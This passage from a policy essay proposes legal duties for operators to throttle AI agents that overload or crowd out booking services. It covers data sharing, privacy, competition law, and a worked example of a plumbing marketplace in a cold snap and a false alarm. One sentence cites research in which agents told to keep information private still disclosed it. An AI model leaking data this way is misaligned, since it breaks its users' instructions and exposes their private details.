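Sometimes neither developers nor clinics see enough of the overall activity. If ten developers' agents hold slots at 50 clinics, each developer knows only about its own agents and each clinic only about its own slots. Stein tracks tool downloads, which can give regulators an early warning. For example, a Google Calendar tool by an outside programmer appeared online in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered one and eight months before OpenAI did. But such signs are far too early and too vague for a clinic to use in deciding when to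 slow its traffic.

Operators and developers could instead share data. A clinic could tell developers how busy its site is and how long agents should wait. A developer could tell a ticket seller that 100,000 of its users want seats at a 20,000-seat arena, so the seller could plan a lottery instead of selling first come, first served.

Most of this requires only counts, which reveal little about any one person unless the numbers are very small. Finding someone who uses agents from two developers to hold two slots is harder, because the clinics and developers need a way to recognise that person. Chan and colleagues point out that the login tokens agents use today each work for only one service and can't link an agent's activity across several. A code computed from each person's email address could link it, but anyone with a list of addresses could compute the same codes and learn who has a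 dental appointment. An independent intermediary could match the records and report only the duplicates.

The agents themselves should not do the sharing; a fixed form with a few numbers is safer. Reid and colleagues cite research in which agents told to keep information private still disclosed it while being helpful, for example by explaining why a time didn't suit their user.

Sharing information can also weaken competition. A ticket seller that learns about the 100,000 fans before the sale may raise its prices. Companies may also be able to raise prices together without an agreement. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% after stations in markets with two or three competitors adopted pricing software, although the programs could not communicate directly. More data about rivals' customers could make this easier. The ticket seller needs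 to know only whether demand exceeds the number of seats, so an intermediary could collect the developers' forecasts and tell the seller only that.

Reid and colleagues say operators have no forum in which to arrange a joint slowdown across several sites, and that it is unclear what legal protection they would have for the interruption. The EU is preparing a protocol for coordinating authorities in a crisis under the DSA, but eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* describes the protocol's subject as large-scale information manipulation. For agents, a regulator would have to approve the thresholds that trigger a slowdown in advance, as the SEC does for stock exchanges.

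### What a duty would have to state

Lawmakers would first have to define which operators a duty covers. The DSA's threshold of 45 million users is simple but misses small operators that people cannot avoid, such as the only agency that offers driving tests. A better test would be whether people have a realistic alternative and whether the harm falls on someone other than the operator. Under that test, a single clinic could be exempt from everything except a requirement to apply its published limits equally. Large developers would need a matching duty to obey such limits and to prevent their agents from hoarding across sites.

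The trigger should be a measurement of the harm itself. For overload, that is traffic as a share of capacity, and for crowding out, it could be how often people without agents succeed compared with people who have them. A credible warning from a developer or another operator should also oblige the operator to investigate, because it can no longer say that it didn't know.

The standard of care should be reasonable and proportionate action, judged by what the operator knew at the time. It should also account for the burden on people whose agents the operator slows, to avoid overblocking.

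The duty should list the permitted measures and require the mildest that is likely to work. An operator might begin by telling agents to wait, then impose equal limits, then allocate by random draw instead of first come, first served. It could pause all agents only for a short, fixed time. Where possible, it should hold an order instead of cancelling it, so that it can release the order if the alarm proves false. The operator would have to apply the same measures to its own agent.

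When an operator limits an agent, it should immediately send the agent a machine-readable notice with the measurement, the threshold and the limit's end time. For short limits, it is enough for the operator to keep its logs and correct mistakes quickly. If a limit lasts more than a day or singles out one developer, those affected should be able to appeal to someone independent.

An operator that follows these rules needs protection from claims by people whose agents it slowed and by people harmed by a surge it failed to stop. The operator should lose that protection if it favours its own agent or ignores good evidence that an alarm is false. Operators that apply a joint threshold approved by a regulator should also be protected from liability under competition law for doing so.

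### A repair marketplace in a cold snap

Suppose most households in a country book plumbers and electricians through one marketplace, so the duty covers it. Its site can serve 5,000 requests a second. The marketplace publishes two thresholds. It slows agents when traffic stays above 4,000 requests a second for two minutes, and it starts drawing lots when people without agents get less than half their proportional share of next-day visits.

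On a freezing morning, boilers fail across the country. People send a marketplace 2,000 requests a second, and 480,000 agents, each checking every two minutes, send another 4,000. The combined 6,000 requests a second would bring the site down. The marketplace does not limit people's requests, but it limits agents, including its own assistant, to a total of 2,000 a second, so each agent can check every four minutes.

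The site stays up, but the limit does little for people without agents. For the next day, 60,000 households want one of 9,000 available visits, and 15,000 of those households have no agent. By ten o'clock the marketplace has sold 4,000 visits, only 300 of them to households without agents. Their proportional share would have been 1,000, so the second threshold applies. The marketplace offers the remaining 5,000 visits in hourly draws, with one entry per address. Households without agents can now expect to win about 1,300, compared with 375 at the earlier rate.

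This second measurement is easy to distort. If many agents pass for people, people seem to be doing better than they are, so the draws start too late or not at all. The marketplace could check the measurement by phoning a sample of customers.

The false alarm comes in March, when a software update makes the site count every request twice. People are sending 1,000 requests a second and agents 1,600, but the counter shows a total of 5,200. It shows 2,000 from people, so the marketplace slows the agents to what it counts as another 2,000, which is really only 1,000. Each of the 192,000 agents can now check only every three minutes and 12 seconds instead of every two minutes.

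One developer runs half of these agents and recorded them sending 800 requests a second. According to the marketplace's notice, they were sending 1,600. The developer reports the difference, and an engineer finds the fault and lifts the limit 40 minutes after it began.

Some households probably missed a cancelled visit because of the mistake. The marketplace would owe them no damages, because it followed its published threshold, slowed its own assistant too and corrected the error promptly. If it had ignored the developer's report until the evening, it would have lost its protection for the rest of the day. It would also have to tell the regulator about the false alarm, because an operator with weekly false alarms needs a more accurate counter. If it had started with a full pause instead of slowing the agents, the counting error would have shut out all 192,000 of them for those 40 minutes.
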